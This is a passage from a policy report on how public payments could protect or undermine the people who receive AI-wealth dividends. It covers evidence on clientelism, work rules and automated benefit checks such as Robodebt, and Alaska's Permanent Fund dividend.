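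The results in Uganda and Uruguay probably differ because a vote for the government meant different things in each country. Uruguay has clean, competitive elections, and a poor family there had little to fear from voting either way. In northern Uganda, a vote for the president may have been partly a way to stay in favour with people who control jobs and public projects. The Ugandan grant was also paid only once, so after 2008 recipients could campaign for the opposition without risking further payments. Most proposals for sharing AI wealth involve regular payments, which a government could stop.

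### Punishing the people who signed

In 2004, Venezuelan voters petitioned for a referendum to remove President Hugo Chávez. His government circulated a list of several million signers through the state bureaucracy, allegedly so that officials could identify and punish them. In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list to people in household surveys. After the list came out, signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 13,000 jobs per million signers. The 5% is an average, so a smaller number of signers could have lost nearly all their earnings.

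Because the signers weren't a random group, they may have worked in occupations or firms that did badly for other reasons, and before-and-after comparisons can only partly allow for that. The surveys also can't show which officials or employers punished them. Still, the signers were ordinary voters, and the list recorded only their signatures.

In 2004 many signers could look for work with a private employer. A decade later private work helped much less, because inflation was destroying wages. The government of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, began selling subsidised food boxes through local committees in 2016. In 2017 it introduced the "homeland card", which had a scannable code and let people claim bonuses and other benefits. Reuters reported in 2018 that the card's database could record a holder's party membership and whether they had voted. At the presidential election that May, the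 ruling party set up red tents near polling stations where people could scan their cards after voting, and Maduro had suggested a prize for those who did.

The ballot stayed secret, so officials could use the card to see who had voted but not for whom. A party that knows which neighbourhoods support it can gain many votes just by raising turnout there. Even with this pressure, official turnout was only about 46%, in an election that much of the opposition boycotted. The reports don't show how many people the card persuaded to vote or how many lost food for refusing, and nobody ran a comparison like the one Hsieh and colleagues made with the petition.

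For people with no wages, a card like this would be more dangerous than the petition list. Punishing a signer in 2004 required a manager willing to dismiss them, and the office lost a worker. The state can stop a payment with one change in a database, and it saves money by doing so. In an economy where labour isn't valuable, the government would lose almost nothing by punishing people this way.

### Why some mayors stop trading favours

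Clientelism, which means giving individuals benefits in exchange for political support, usually works through mayors and local brokers who know the families involved, so it doesn't need a national database. Not all officials who are able to trade favours do so.

In Argentina, mayors have considerable influence over who receives social benefits. Some use it to build a following, while a minority publicly refuse to take personal credit or ask for anything in return. Weitz-Shapiro's *What Wins Votes* (2012) explains the difference by a drawback that earlier work had overlooked. Trading favours wins votes among the poor but loses them among better-off residents, who dislike the practice and don't benefit from it. A summary in The Monkey Cage, *Why Some Politicians Stop Buying Votes* (2013), gives two conditions for a mayor to give up the practice: a large share of residents who aren't poor and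 serious competition at the polls.

Suppose trading favours raises a mayor's support among poor voters from 50% to 60% but lowers it by 15 percentage points among better-off voters. In a town where 80% of voters are poor, the mayor gains 8 votes per hundred voters and loses 3. Where only 40% are poor, the mayor gains 4 and loses 9, so a mayor in a close race would stop trading favours.

Competition alone doesn't end the practice, then. In a poor town, a close race may simply make each purchased vote more valuable. Weitz-Shapiro compares towns that differ in many ways, so something other than poverty and competition may explain the result. If the account is right, though, a country where most people have come to depend on public payments would have fewer voters secure enough to object when officials hand out those payments as favours. This would depend heavily on how generous the payments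 were, since people who live well on a dividend can still resent a mayor who trades in favours.

### What a secure income does to a mayor's hold

Clientelism often works like insurance. A family in a dry region may vote for a mayor it dislikes because the mayor sends a water truck when the rains fail. If drought comes one year in four and the truck is then worth 400 to the family, the mayor's goodwill is worth an average of 100 a year. If the family had its own water supply and the truck were worth only 100 in a drought, the goodwill would be worth 25 a year, and the family might decide that its vote was worth more than that.

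Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, tested this idea in north-eastern Brazil by building household water cisterns, assigned at random among 425 clusters of neighbours in 40 municipalities. *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?*, by Miller de Figueiredo, reports a sample of 1,308 families, 615 of them in the group that received cisterns. Those families asked politicians for fewer private favours, and the drop was largest among people who probably already had such an arrangement with a politician. The researchers also linked recipients to electronic voting results at their polling places and found fewer votes for the sitting mayor. This evidence is stronger than most in the field because it uses real votes. Another team repeated the analysis in 2023 and got the same results, according to a reply by Bobonis and colleagues.

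The theory behind the trial also explains why such programmes meet resistance. In the model, which Bobonis and colleagues set out in an online appendix, politicians who rely on trading favours weaken policies for the poor because secure people need fewer favours. By that logic, some opponents of a secure AI dividend would be local politicians who pay very little towards it.

Regular cash seems to have effects similar to those of cisterns. Bolsa Família, Brazil's large cash programme, paid more than 20 million households at least 600 reais a month in 2024. Frey (2019), in *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement*, compared towns where enrolment differed for reasons largely outside the towns' control. Where the programme reached more people, sitting mayors lost some of their advantage, stronger candidates ran against them, and parties known for clientelism lost support. Mayors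 also spent more on the poor. Frey attributes these effects to the fact that Bolsa Família bypasses local politicians.

Because town-level results can't show who changed their vote, Phillips (2025), in *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence*, surveyed 1,881 poor households in 27 north-eastern municipalities in 2017. The survey compared recipients with people on the waiting list, who had passed the same test but were not yet receiving money. Among recipients, 94% said they would refuse a hypothetical offer to buy their vote, compared with 79% of similar people on the waiting list. But recipients were no more likely to have voted against the mayor.

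Votes depended on how many people in the town received the money. When coverage was 10 points higher, the odds that a resident had voted for the mayor were about 65% lower among non-recipients and 63% lower among recipients. Phillips explains this by "collective confidence". Voting against a mayor who is certain to win brings only risk, since the mayor may remember. If a favour is worth 100 and the mayor has a 95% chance of winning, a disloyal voter can expect to lose 95. If enough neighbours become harder to buy that the mayor's chance falls to 40%, the expected loss falls to 40, even for someone who receives no payment.

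The estimate is probably too large. Coverage in the 27 towns ranged from 18% to 64%. If the same effect held across that range, a mayor with 80% support in the town with the lowest coverage would have about 3% in the town with the highest. Towns with many recipients must differ in other ways that lower the mayor's vote. The offer that people refused was also hypothetical. The effect also does not hold everywhere. Phillips cites a study by Julien Labonne, which found that a cash programme in the Philippines raised local incumbents' vote share.

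If Phillips is right about the mechanism, a payment to everyone would do more to free people from local pressure than the same payment to a few. It might also restore some of the ability to act together that people lose when they stop sharing a workplace.

### An entitlement and a favour

The rules of Progresa and Bolsa Família leave officials little room to favour friends. Progresa's budget included a fixed formula for allocating the money, and a new federal agency ran the programme without the state governors. Officials could not expand it in the six months before an election, and its printed materials told recipients that no candidate could grant or withhold the benefit. Progresa replaced Pronasol as the main poverty programme, which had been better at winning support for the PRI than at reducing poverty. Bolsa Família pays directly into bank accounts, publishes the names of recipients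 every month and caps enrolment in each town based on an estimate of local poverty. Mayors still influence how many families sign up, and local staff have some discretion in applying the conditions on school and health visits. Brazilians told researchers that politicians don't use the programme to buy votes, even in places where vote buying is common.

Clear rules for choosing recipients also seem to stop politicians from getting credit for projects they didn't run. In Bangladesh, Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak found that politicians tried to associate themselves with projects run by charities. People gave them partial credit when it wasn't clear who had chosen the recipients, and none when the rules were clear.

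| Benefit | Who could take it from one person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cistern in Brazil | Practically nobody | Fewer requests for favours and fewer votes for mayors |
| One-off grant in Uganda | Nobody, once paid | Slightly more support for the opposition |
| Progresa in Mexico | A federal agency, under published rules | No clear effect on votes |
| Bolsa Família in Brazil | A national ministry, under published rules | Mayors lost part of their advantage |
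| Job in Venezuela | An employer or manager who knew of the list | Signers lost earnings and jobs |
| Town benefits in Argentina | Often the mayor | Votes from the poor, losses among the better-off |

The table makes rules look more decisive than the evidence supports. The benefits differ in size, kind and country as well as in who controls them. No study here gave some people a benefit as a right and others the same benefit at an official's discretion, an experiment that would settle whether rules make the difference. Governments that adopt strict rules may already have been less inclined to abuse benefits. Mexico wrote its rules as the PRI was losing its grip on power, and Venezuela's list came from a government under threat of removal. A payment that nobody can withhold from an individual can also still serve a party. In Mongolia, parties competed before elections by promising everyone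 cash from mining.

These results leave a larger gap when applied to AI wealth. In Brazil the national government pays, so recipients depend less on their mayors, and the mayors lose influence. If nearly everyone lived on a payment from one government, they would have no other source to fall back on, and the question would be whether they dared vote against that government. Only the Ugandan study comes close to testing this, with a single grant that the government could not reclaim. Recipients in the other programmes also had some income from work, which most people without jobs in an automated economy would lack.

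Even good rules may not make people feel safe. Bolsa Família was not a full legal entitlement because it depended on the budget, and at least two million eligible people were on the waiting list in 2017. One weekend in May 2013, when the programme was almost ten years old, a rumour spread that it was about to end. Nearly a million people, most of them in the north-east, went to bank branches and other payment points to withdraw their money.

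## Trials and programme records on work rules and spending limits

The families who rushed to the bank in 2013 feared that Bolsa Família would end for everyone. More often, people lose payments individually, when an office decides they have broken a rule. This can happen even if no politician wants to punish opponents, because any check wrongly fails some people who meet the rule. The mistake does most harm to people who have no wage to fall back on.

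### How a condition removes eligible people

Governments commonly attach four kinds of conditions to payments. Work rules require recipients to have a job, look for one, or do unpaid service. Behaviour rules cover things like school attendance and medical check-ups. Identity checks require proof that the person collecting the money is the one entitled to it. Spending limits restrict what recipients can buy with the money.

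Under the first three, people who meet the rule can still lose the payment because they can't prove it. The letter may go to an old address, an employer may not issue payslips, or a scanner may fail to read fingerprints worn smooth by farm work. With a spending limit, the money arrives, but a tenant whose landlord takes only cash can't use it to pay rent.

Officials also differ in what they count as a failure. The usual penalty is a sanction, which withholds some or all of a payment for a time. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2016 that some contractors running a back-to-work programme referred more than twice as many people for sanctions as others serving similar people in the same area. In Florida, Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers invented case files that differed only in details such as the client's apparent race. In *Deciding to Discipline*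 (2009), they found that a discrediting detail, such as an earlier sanction, made managers more likely to sanction Black clients but not white ones.

### Work rules in Arkansas and Virginia

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to impose a work requirement on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Under the rule, as described in *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019), recipients aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on a job, training or community service, or show that they were exempt, and report this online every month. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost their insurance. By December, Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people. A federal judge halted the requirement the following March.

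About 18,000 of the 100,000 people the state had targeted ultimately lost Medicaid coverage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019). Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults before and after the change. The share without insurance in the targeted age group rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, according to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, the health research foundation that supported the study. Employment in that group fell from 42.4% to 38.9%, but it fell by a similar amount among people the rule didn't cover, so the rule doesn't seem to have affected employment.

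The survey also suggested that more than 95% of the targeted people already met the rule or should have been exempt. If so, at most about 5,000 of the 100,000 were breaking it, and at least 13,000 of the 18,000 people the state removed were eligible, even if it caught everyone who was breaking the rule. This figure is rough because it combines a survey with an official count. The survey also suggests why eligible people were removed. A third of the targeted people with this kind of insurance had heard nothing about the policy, and nearly half of all targeted people didn't know whether it applied to them. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper about official forecasts of insurance coverage, also cites trouble with the reporting system and a lack of internet access.

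*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), a follow-up survey of 2,706 adults in Arkansas and three other states, found that most of the coverage losses reversed after the judge's order and that employment still hadn't risen. Many people who lost coverage had put off care or medicines in the meantime. Restoring the coverage took a lawsuit brought by someone outside the programme.

The work rule for food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), allows a cleaner test because it stopped at age 50. Adults under that age without disabilities or children at home had to work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or they could receive only three months of benefits in three years. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) compared people just under 50 with people just over it, using official records from Virginia, which had suspended the rule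 during the recession and brought it back in October 2013.

Eighteen months later, about 40 of every 100 existing recipients were still on the programme if the rule applied to them, compared with about 63 if it didn't. The rule cut participation by 53% when people who might otherwise have joined are included. Gray and colleagues found no effect on employment and could rule out an average rise of more than 3.5 percentage points. Even at that upper limit, more than six people would have left food stamps for every one who gained a job. There were signs of higher earnings among people near one eligibility threshold, but the rule affected homeless people and those who had no earnings before it returned the most.

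The case for work rules is stronger in the cash welfare programmes of the 1990s. Gray and colleagues cite a number of studies in which the rules raised employment, although total income fell because many families left the programmes without finding work. On food stamps, a review from the left-leaning Brookings Institution and one for the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) both found that participation usually falls under work rules, but they differ on employment. The Brookings review concluded that the rules don't raise it, according to Hardy's *SNAP work requirements don’t boost jobs, but drop participation, research finds*, written for the news service Stateline. The AEI review found the evidence on jobs too complicated for such a firm conclusion.

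### The national Medicaid rule

A tax and spending law that President Trump signed in 2025 extends the Arkansas idea to most of the country from January 2027. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out the terms in its *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). Adults aged 19 to 64 in the affected groups must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month. That income equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt. If a state can't confirm that someone complies, it must give them 30 days to show that they do.

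Nearly 20 million people had the kind of Medicaid covered by the new work requirements, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Supporters expect the requirements to save $300 billion over ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured by 2034.

Few states were enforcing the rule by early December 2026. In *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, a survey by the health policy organisation KFF, Iowa, Montana and Nebraska said they would start early. Nebraska began with new applicants on 1 May and existing recipients on 1 July, and Iowa was due to start on 1 December. On 13 November CMS allowed states to check people from January without removing anyone until the end of June 2027. States had until 11 December to decide whether to take the extra time, and about a dozen had said they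 would. Democrats plan to repeal the rule when they take control of Congress in January, though Trump could veto the repeal.

A Nebraska spokesperson told NPR, in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), that the launch of the state's Medicaid work requirement had been very successful, with 86% of applicants passing and 93% of existing recipients keeping their insurance. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), written by a critic of the policy, points out that 92% of the people who lost coverage at renewal lost it for failing to supply information. These figures are compatible. The 92% figure doesn't show how many of those people were working or exempt, but it does mean that the state removed them without finding out.

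In the same data, 97% of the 2,449 people whom Nebraska renewed because of their work or other activities met the income test. States can often check this more easily using records they already hold, and CMS has urged them to do so before asking anyone for paperwork.

Small losses at each renewal also add up, and the law doubles renewals to two a year. If each renewal removed 7% of recipients and none of them got back on, 13.5% would be gone after one year and about half after five. The real figure would probably be lower, since people can reapply and the first checks may remove those with the least paperwork. The same law extended the food stamp work rule to people up to 64 and to parents of teenagers, and participation has already fallen faster than forecasters expected, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. In Arizona it fell by about half, and officials there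 blamed the state's own difficulties with the new rules.

Eli McCreary, who had kidney cancer, diabetes and a chronic lung disease, was one of the people affected in Nebraska. He told NPR that he cancelled a scan after a call centre said he hadn't met his work requirement. Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million for contractors to implement the Medicaid changes. Firms that are paid to check whether people meet conditions have a reason to want more conditions.

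### What conditions achieved in Malawi

Behaviour rules have better evidence behind them than work rules. In the best-known trial, Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler gave monthly cash to unmarried schoolgirls and young women aged 13 to 22 and their families in Malawi's Zomba district in 2008 and 2009. Lotteries decided which areas received money and whether the girls there had to attend school at least 80% of the time to be paid.

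Attaching conditions to cash had the intended effect on schooling. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird and colleagues, 2011) reports that unconditional cash reduced school dropout by only 43% as much as conditional cash, and that girls in the conditional group did better in English reading.

But unconditional cash did more than conditional cash to prevent early marriage and pregnancy. After two years, girls in Malawi who received it were 44% less likely to have married and 27% less likely to have been pregnant than girls who got nothing. The whole difference between the two kinds of payment came from girls who left school. Those on conditional payments lost the money, while those on unconditional payments kept it and could put off marriage.

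Neither design was clearly better over a longer period. Baird and colleagues followed up more than two years after the payments stopped and found that the gains from unconditional cash had largely disappeared. Girls who had left school before the trial, and who were paid only if they went back, had lasting gains in schooling and married later. None of these girls got unconditional cash, so we can't tell how much the condition contributed.

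Other trials suggest that a condition sometimes works mostly through the information it conveys. In Morocco, Najy Benhassine and colleagues tested cash that officials described as help with schooling but paid whether or not the child attended. It raised school participation considerably, and adding an attendance rule made almost no difference. In a 2014 review of 35 studies, Baird, Francisco Ferreira and colleagues found that programmes with no conditions, or with conditions nobody enforced, raised the odds of enrolment by 18–25%, while programmes that monitored attendance and penalised absence raised them by 60%.

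These results justify conditions where governments want a specific behaviour, can measure it, and have schools for the children to attend. They offer less support for conditions on an AI dividend, which is meant to replace lost income. If the purpose is to keep people out of poverty, the scheme fails whenever it denies someone money for not meeting a condition.

### Whether conditions win taxpayers' consent

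Supporters also argue that people who pay for a programme will support it for longer if they believe the recipients deserve it. Ariel Fiszbein and Norbert Schady made this case for conditional cash in a 2009 World Bank report, which described conditions as a kind of contract between the state and poor parents. On the day Nebraska's rule began, Governor Jim Pillen said welfare should be "a hand up, not a hand out", ABC News reported.

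In a KFF poll in early 2025, about six in ten American adults supported work rules for Medicaid. Support fell to about a third when the pollsters said that most recipients already worked and that many risked losing coverage over paperwork. It rose to more than three quarters when the pollsters instead said that the rules could save money for groups such as elderly people and children. Much of the support therefore depends on what people believe about recipients.

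The 1996 US welfare reform attached strict work rules and time limits to cash welfare, and some of its supporters hoped that voters would then become more willing to help the poor. Soss and Schram looked for this change in two decades of opinion surveys and found hardly any (*A Public Transformed?*, 2007). Congress also never raised the programme's federal grant to match inflation. This is only one case, and conditions may help elsewhere. Mexico and Brazil kept large conditional programmes through changes of government.

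The argument also depends on a large group of working taxpayers who resent paying for people who don't work. If most people lived on the payment, that group would be small, and most of the money would come from companies and their shareholders. They might still ask for conditions, but possibly because, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, owners want a payment that rebels would lose.

### Debts that a computer raised

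Governments used to need staff to check whether people met benefit conditions, which limited how often they checked. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that monitoring these conditions cost around £200 million a year, compared with £30–50 million for applying sanctions. Automation makes the checks cheap, but two governments have already had automated checks go wrong.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a savings measure in the 2015 budget. Unemployed people reported their earnings every fortnight, and the benefits agency compared these figures with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the system sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights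 and calculated the debt from that average.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which stops for anyone who earns A$1,000 or more. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so it treats her as never entitled to the benefit and bills her for the full A$6,500 she received.

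Staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money, and the agency could take the debt out of their current benefits or tax refunds, or pass it to debt collectors.

The government's own lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt started, that averaging people's income to calculate debts didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against some of the debts, but the tribunal didn't publish these decisions and the agency didn't challenge them in a higher court, so other recipients never learned of them. In November 2019 the government conceded in a federal court case that one such debt was invalid. According to the judge who approved a later settlement, the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission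 led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In the Netherlands, officials harmed parents while investigating childcare benefit claims that software had selected. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance, and parents paid part of the childcare fees themselves. After a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs that had claimed Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action, and the authority began to use a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. An official examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored highly, and the authority often stopped payments during the review.

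The authority then applied an all-or-nothing rule. If parents received €12,000 in a year and should have paid €1,200 themselves, but could prove they had paid only €1,100, it could demand the whole €12,000 back. It also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

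Better software would have fixed the Australian arithmetic, but the Dutch rule would have been just as harsh with a perfect model. In both countries, people lost payments or were charged debts before anyone had established that they were at fault. They also waited a long time for a hearing, although both countries have independent courts and free elections. An automated country could check everyone's payments every day, so the safer default would be to keep paying until a human had reviewed the case and the recipient had had a chance to respond.

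### Identity checks in India

Leaving out all checks can also harm recipients, because somebody may take the money before it reaches them. In Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, officials and middlemen stole from a rural jobs programme and from pensions, partly by claiming wages for people who hadn't worked. The state introduced smartcards that let local agents identify recipients by fingerprint. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded it to choose by lottery which of 157 sub-districts, home to about 19 million people, would get them first.

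*Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that the cards cut leakage, the share of spending that never reached recipients, by roughly two fifths in the jobs programme. Households in areas with the cards earned about a quarter more from the programme, although the government spent no more on it. Payments came sooner and more predictably, and nine in ten users preferred the new system. The cards shut out fewer people than one might fear, probably because the state didn't insist on them. After two years, only about half of payments in these areas went through a fingerprint check.

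The eastern state of Jharkhand was stricter. It began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, when poor households bought subsidised grain from licensed shops. The three economists ran another randomised study, covering 15 million people, and report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) that the requirement didn't reduce leakage at first, because dealers could still hand over less grain than they recorded. But it made collecting grain 17% more costly for recipients in time and money. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, a little under a quarter of the total, received 10% less.

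The government then used the new records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and sent each shop less. Leakage dropped sharply, but so did the amount recipients got, because some dealers passed the cut on to their customers.

The two states differed in more than strictness, since one programme paid cash and the other supplied grain through shopkeepers who could steal it. Andhra Pradesh still gained a great deal from a check that people could fail and still be paid. A universal payment would need a similar check, at least to stop people from claiming twice or under invented names, but it would need fewer checks than most programmes because officials wouldn't have to ask about work, income or family.

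### Limits on what the money can buy

In 2016 Australia began trialling a cashless debit card in a few areas where many people received benefits, starting with Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley region in Western Australia. The government put 80% of each person's benefit on the card, which couldn't be used to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. It applied to most working-age recipients in the trial areas, whether or not they drank or gambled, and in the first two areas most people on the card were Aboriginal.

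An early evaluation of Australia's Cashless Debit Card, done for the government, found that some people said they drank and gambled less. The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that weaknesses in the monitoring made it hard to say whether social harm had fallen. A later University of Adelaide evaluation also found that people reported drinking less, but it couldn't separate the card's effect from that of other policies. More than 17,000 people were on the card when a new government abolished it in 2022.

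A similar scheme may have done harm. From 2007 the Australian government restricted how people in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory could spend half of their benefits, a policy meant to help children. It introduced the policy in one community after another, and Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn compared babies born before and after it reached each community. They found that babies who were in the womb when it arrived weighed less at birth, and suggest that the rollout may have disrupted families' income.

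By the end of 2025 the US Department of Agriculture had approved bans in 18 states on using food stamps to buy items such as fizzy drinks, energy drinks or sweets, with most of the bans due to start during 2026. The best earlier test is a trial in Minnesota by Lisa Harnack and colleagues (2016), who gave 279 low-income adults a food benefit under different rules. Banning sugary foods while adding a bonus for fruit and vegetables improved people's diets more than either measure did alone. The participants weren't receiving food stamps at the time, and they knew that researchers were studying what they ate.

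Anyone with other money can easily get round these bans. A household that spends $300 of food stamps and $300 of its own money on groceries can pay cash for its $40 of fizzy drinks and change nothing else. If it had no cash of its own, it could not buy the drinks. The same ban therefore restricts people much more as their wages disappear. Producers of permitted goods would also gain customers who could not switch to banned products, so whoever wrote the list would face heavy lobbying.

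### What recipients learn about speaking up

Conditions can also make people less likely to complain about them. Soss's *Lessons of Welfare* found, through long interviews, that welfare clients came to see government as unresponsive, while people on disability insurance did not. The two groups described quite different dealings with the state.

Caseworkers had wide power over welfare clients. The office called clients in for reviews, asked about their private lives, and could cut their benefits if they missed an appointment. Many decided that complaining was pointless or might annoy the person who controlled their income. Disability recipients mostly contacted their agency when they needed something, and it usually answered. Each group judged government in general by its own agency. Soss also used national surveys to compare welfare clients with otherwise similar people, and found that the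 clients voted less.

Since disability recipients had worked and tended to be older, part of the gap may have existed before either group dealt with a benefits office. Two findings suggest that the programme itself mattered. Welfare mothers who also had children in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it runs, were more confident about speaking up. In 2010 Sarah Bruch, Myra Marx Ferree and Soss, using a larger survey of families, again found less political participation among people on the most controlling kind of aid, but not among those on programmes with fewer demands.

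Pensioners gained political strength from their payments without ever having to please a caseworker. If displaced people had to report to one every month, they might lack the confidence to vote in defence of their payment, even if there were enough of them to protect it.

### Work rules where there is no work

A work requirement can save money without changing anyone's habits, because it discourages people who don't need help from applying, as Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1992. Suppose a benefit is worth 500 a month and requires 80 hours of community service. Someone who could earn 15 an hour would give up 1,200 in wages to get it and won't apply, but someone who can't find a job gives up no wages and will.

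If nobody could sell their labour, an hour would have no market price, so the rule would stop sorting people in this way. It would still remove people, but according to their health, their caring duties and how well they cope with forms.

The Medicaid rule lets states excuse people from its work requirement in counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or at least 1.5 times the national average. The exception is optional and short-term, and it would work badly in a slow national decline in jobs. If unemployment rose to 7.5% in every county, none would reach either threshold. The official rate could also stay low while hiring fell sharply, because people who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

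Governments could instead let people meet the rule through community service, as the Medicaid rule does. If 5 million people each had to do 80 hours a month, somebody would have to find and supervise the equivalent of 2.5 million full-time jobs. The Works Progress Administration, the US public jobs agency of the Great Depression, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, but it paid them wages to build roads, schools and airports that the country wanted.

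Sperling's proposal to spend AI revenue on jobs in care and education would give workers leverage, because they could withhold their labour. Service that exists only to satisfy a work rule gives claimants no such leverage, because if they refused to do it, they would lose their income and the government would save the money.

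## Case histories of public wealth funds and dividends

Work rules and identity checks cause individual people to lose payments, but even a payment with hardly any rules can shrink for everyone. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal sum every year since 1982 and requires little more than a year's residence, so its history is the best guide to how an unconditional dividend fares over decades.

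### What Alaska protected

In the mid-1970s Alaska expected a lot of oil money, and Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of it before legislators could waste it. In 1976 voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund. The first deposit was $734,000. By the end of 2025 the fund held $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

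Alaska's 1976 amendment treats the fund's principal and income differently. The principal stays in the fund permanently, and the state can use it only for investments that earn income. Spending it would take another amendment, which needs two thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. The income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". An older clause in the constitution bars dedicating revenue to a special purpose, because the framers wanted legislators to compare all spending afresh each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but for forty years it was unclear whether the exception also covered money coming out.

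According to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the legislature decided in 1980 to pay every adult $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982 for treating newcomers unequally, and the legislature replaced it with $1,000 for everyone who had lived there for six months. Alaska adopted equal shares because of this ruling, before Buchanan and Congleton recommended them on principle.

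After that, a formula set the dividend. The fund's managers took 21% of its total net income over the last five years, and half of that went to residents in equal shares. If the fund earned $2 billion in each of five years, 21% of the $10 billion total would be $2.1 billion, and half of that would give 625,000 people $1,680 each. A bad year stayed in the total for five years, so the dividend fell after the financial crisis, from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012.

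Hammond hoped the cheque would create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would defend the fund against politicians. The test came in 1999, when oil production had fallen by about half since 1988 and the state faced a gap of about $1 billion in a $2.3 billion budget. Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators proposed to trim the dividend and spend some of the fund's income on public services. Supporters of the plan raised $552,000, a third of it from major oil companies, Reuters reported in the Deseret News. Many backers feared that the alternative was heavier taxes on industry.

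Voters rejected the plan by 153,996 to 30,994, or 83% to 17%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. One firm nearly always wins a contest against a thousand people, but voters here had two advantages. Everyone knew what they had at stake, since the last cheque had been for $1,540.88, and voting took only a few minutes. The vote was only advisory, but no governor cut the dividend for the next 17 years.

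### How Alaska's cheque lost its formula

Oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s. In May 2016 the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but did not. Walker could make the cut without anyone's agreement, whereas Knowles had asked the voters first.

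One sitting and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature reserve the fund's income for dividends by law, so that the money moved automatically and the governor had nothing to veto. In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* that the amendment allowed the legislature to reserve only the money going into the fund. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

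Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it. Alaska Public Media (2017) calculated that the formula would have paid about $2,350 in 2017, but the legislature paid $1,100. The figures below come mostly from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Dividend per person | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|
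| 2014 | $1,884 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature |
| 2018 | $1,600 | Legislature |
| 2019 | $1,606 | Legislature |
| 2020 | $992 | Legislature |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Legislature |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature |

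The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation (Stone, 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won office in 2018 after promising full dividends, and his budgets kept proposing them, including about $3,900 for 2025. Legislators of both parties approved far less every year, so people who voted for full dividends didn't get them even though their candidate won.

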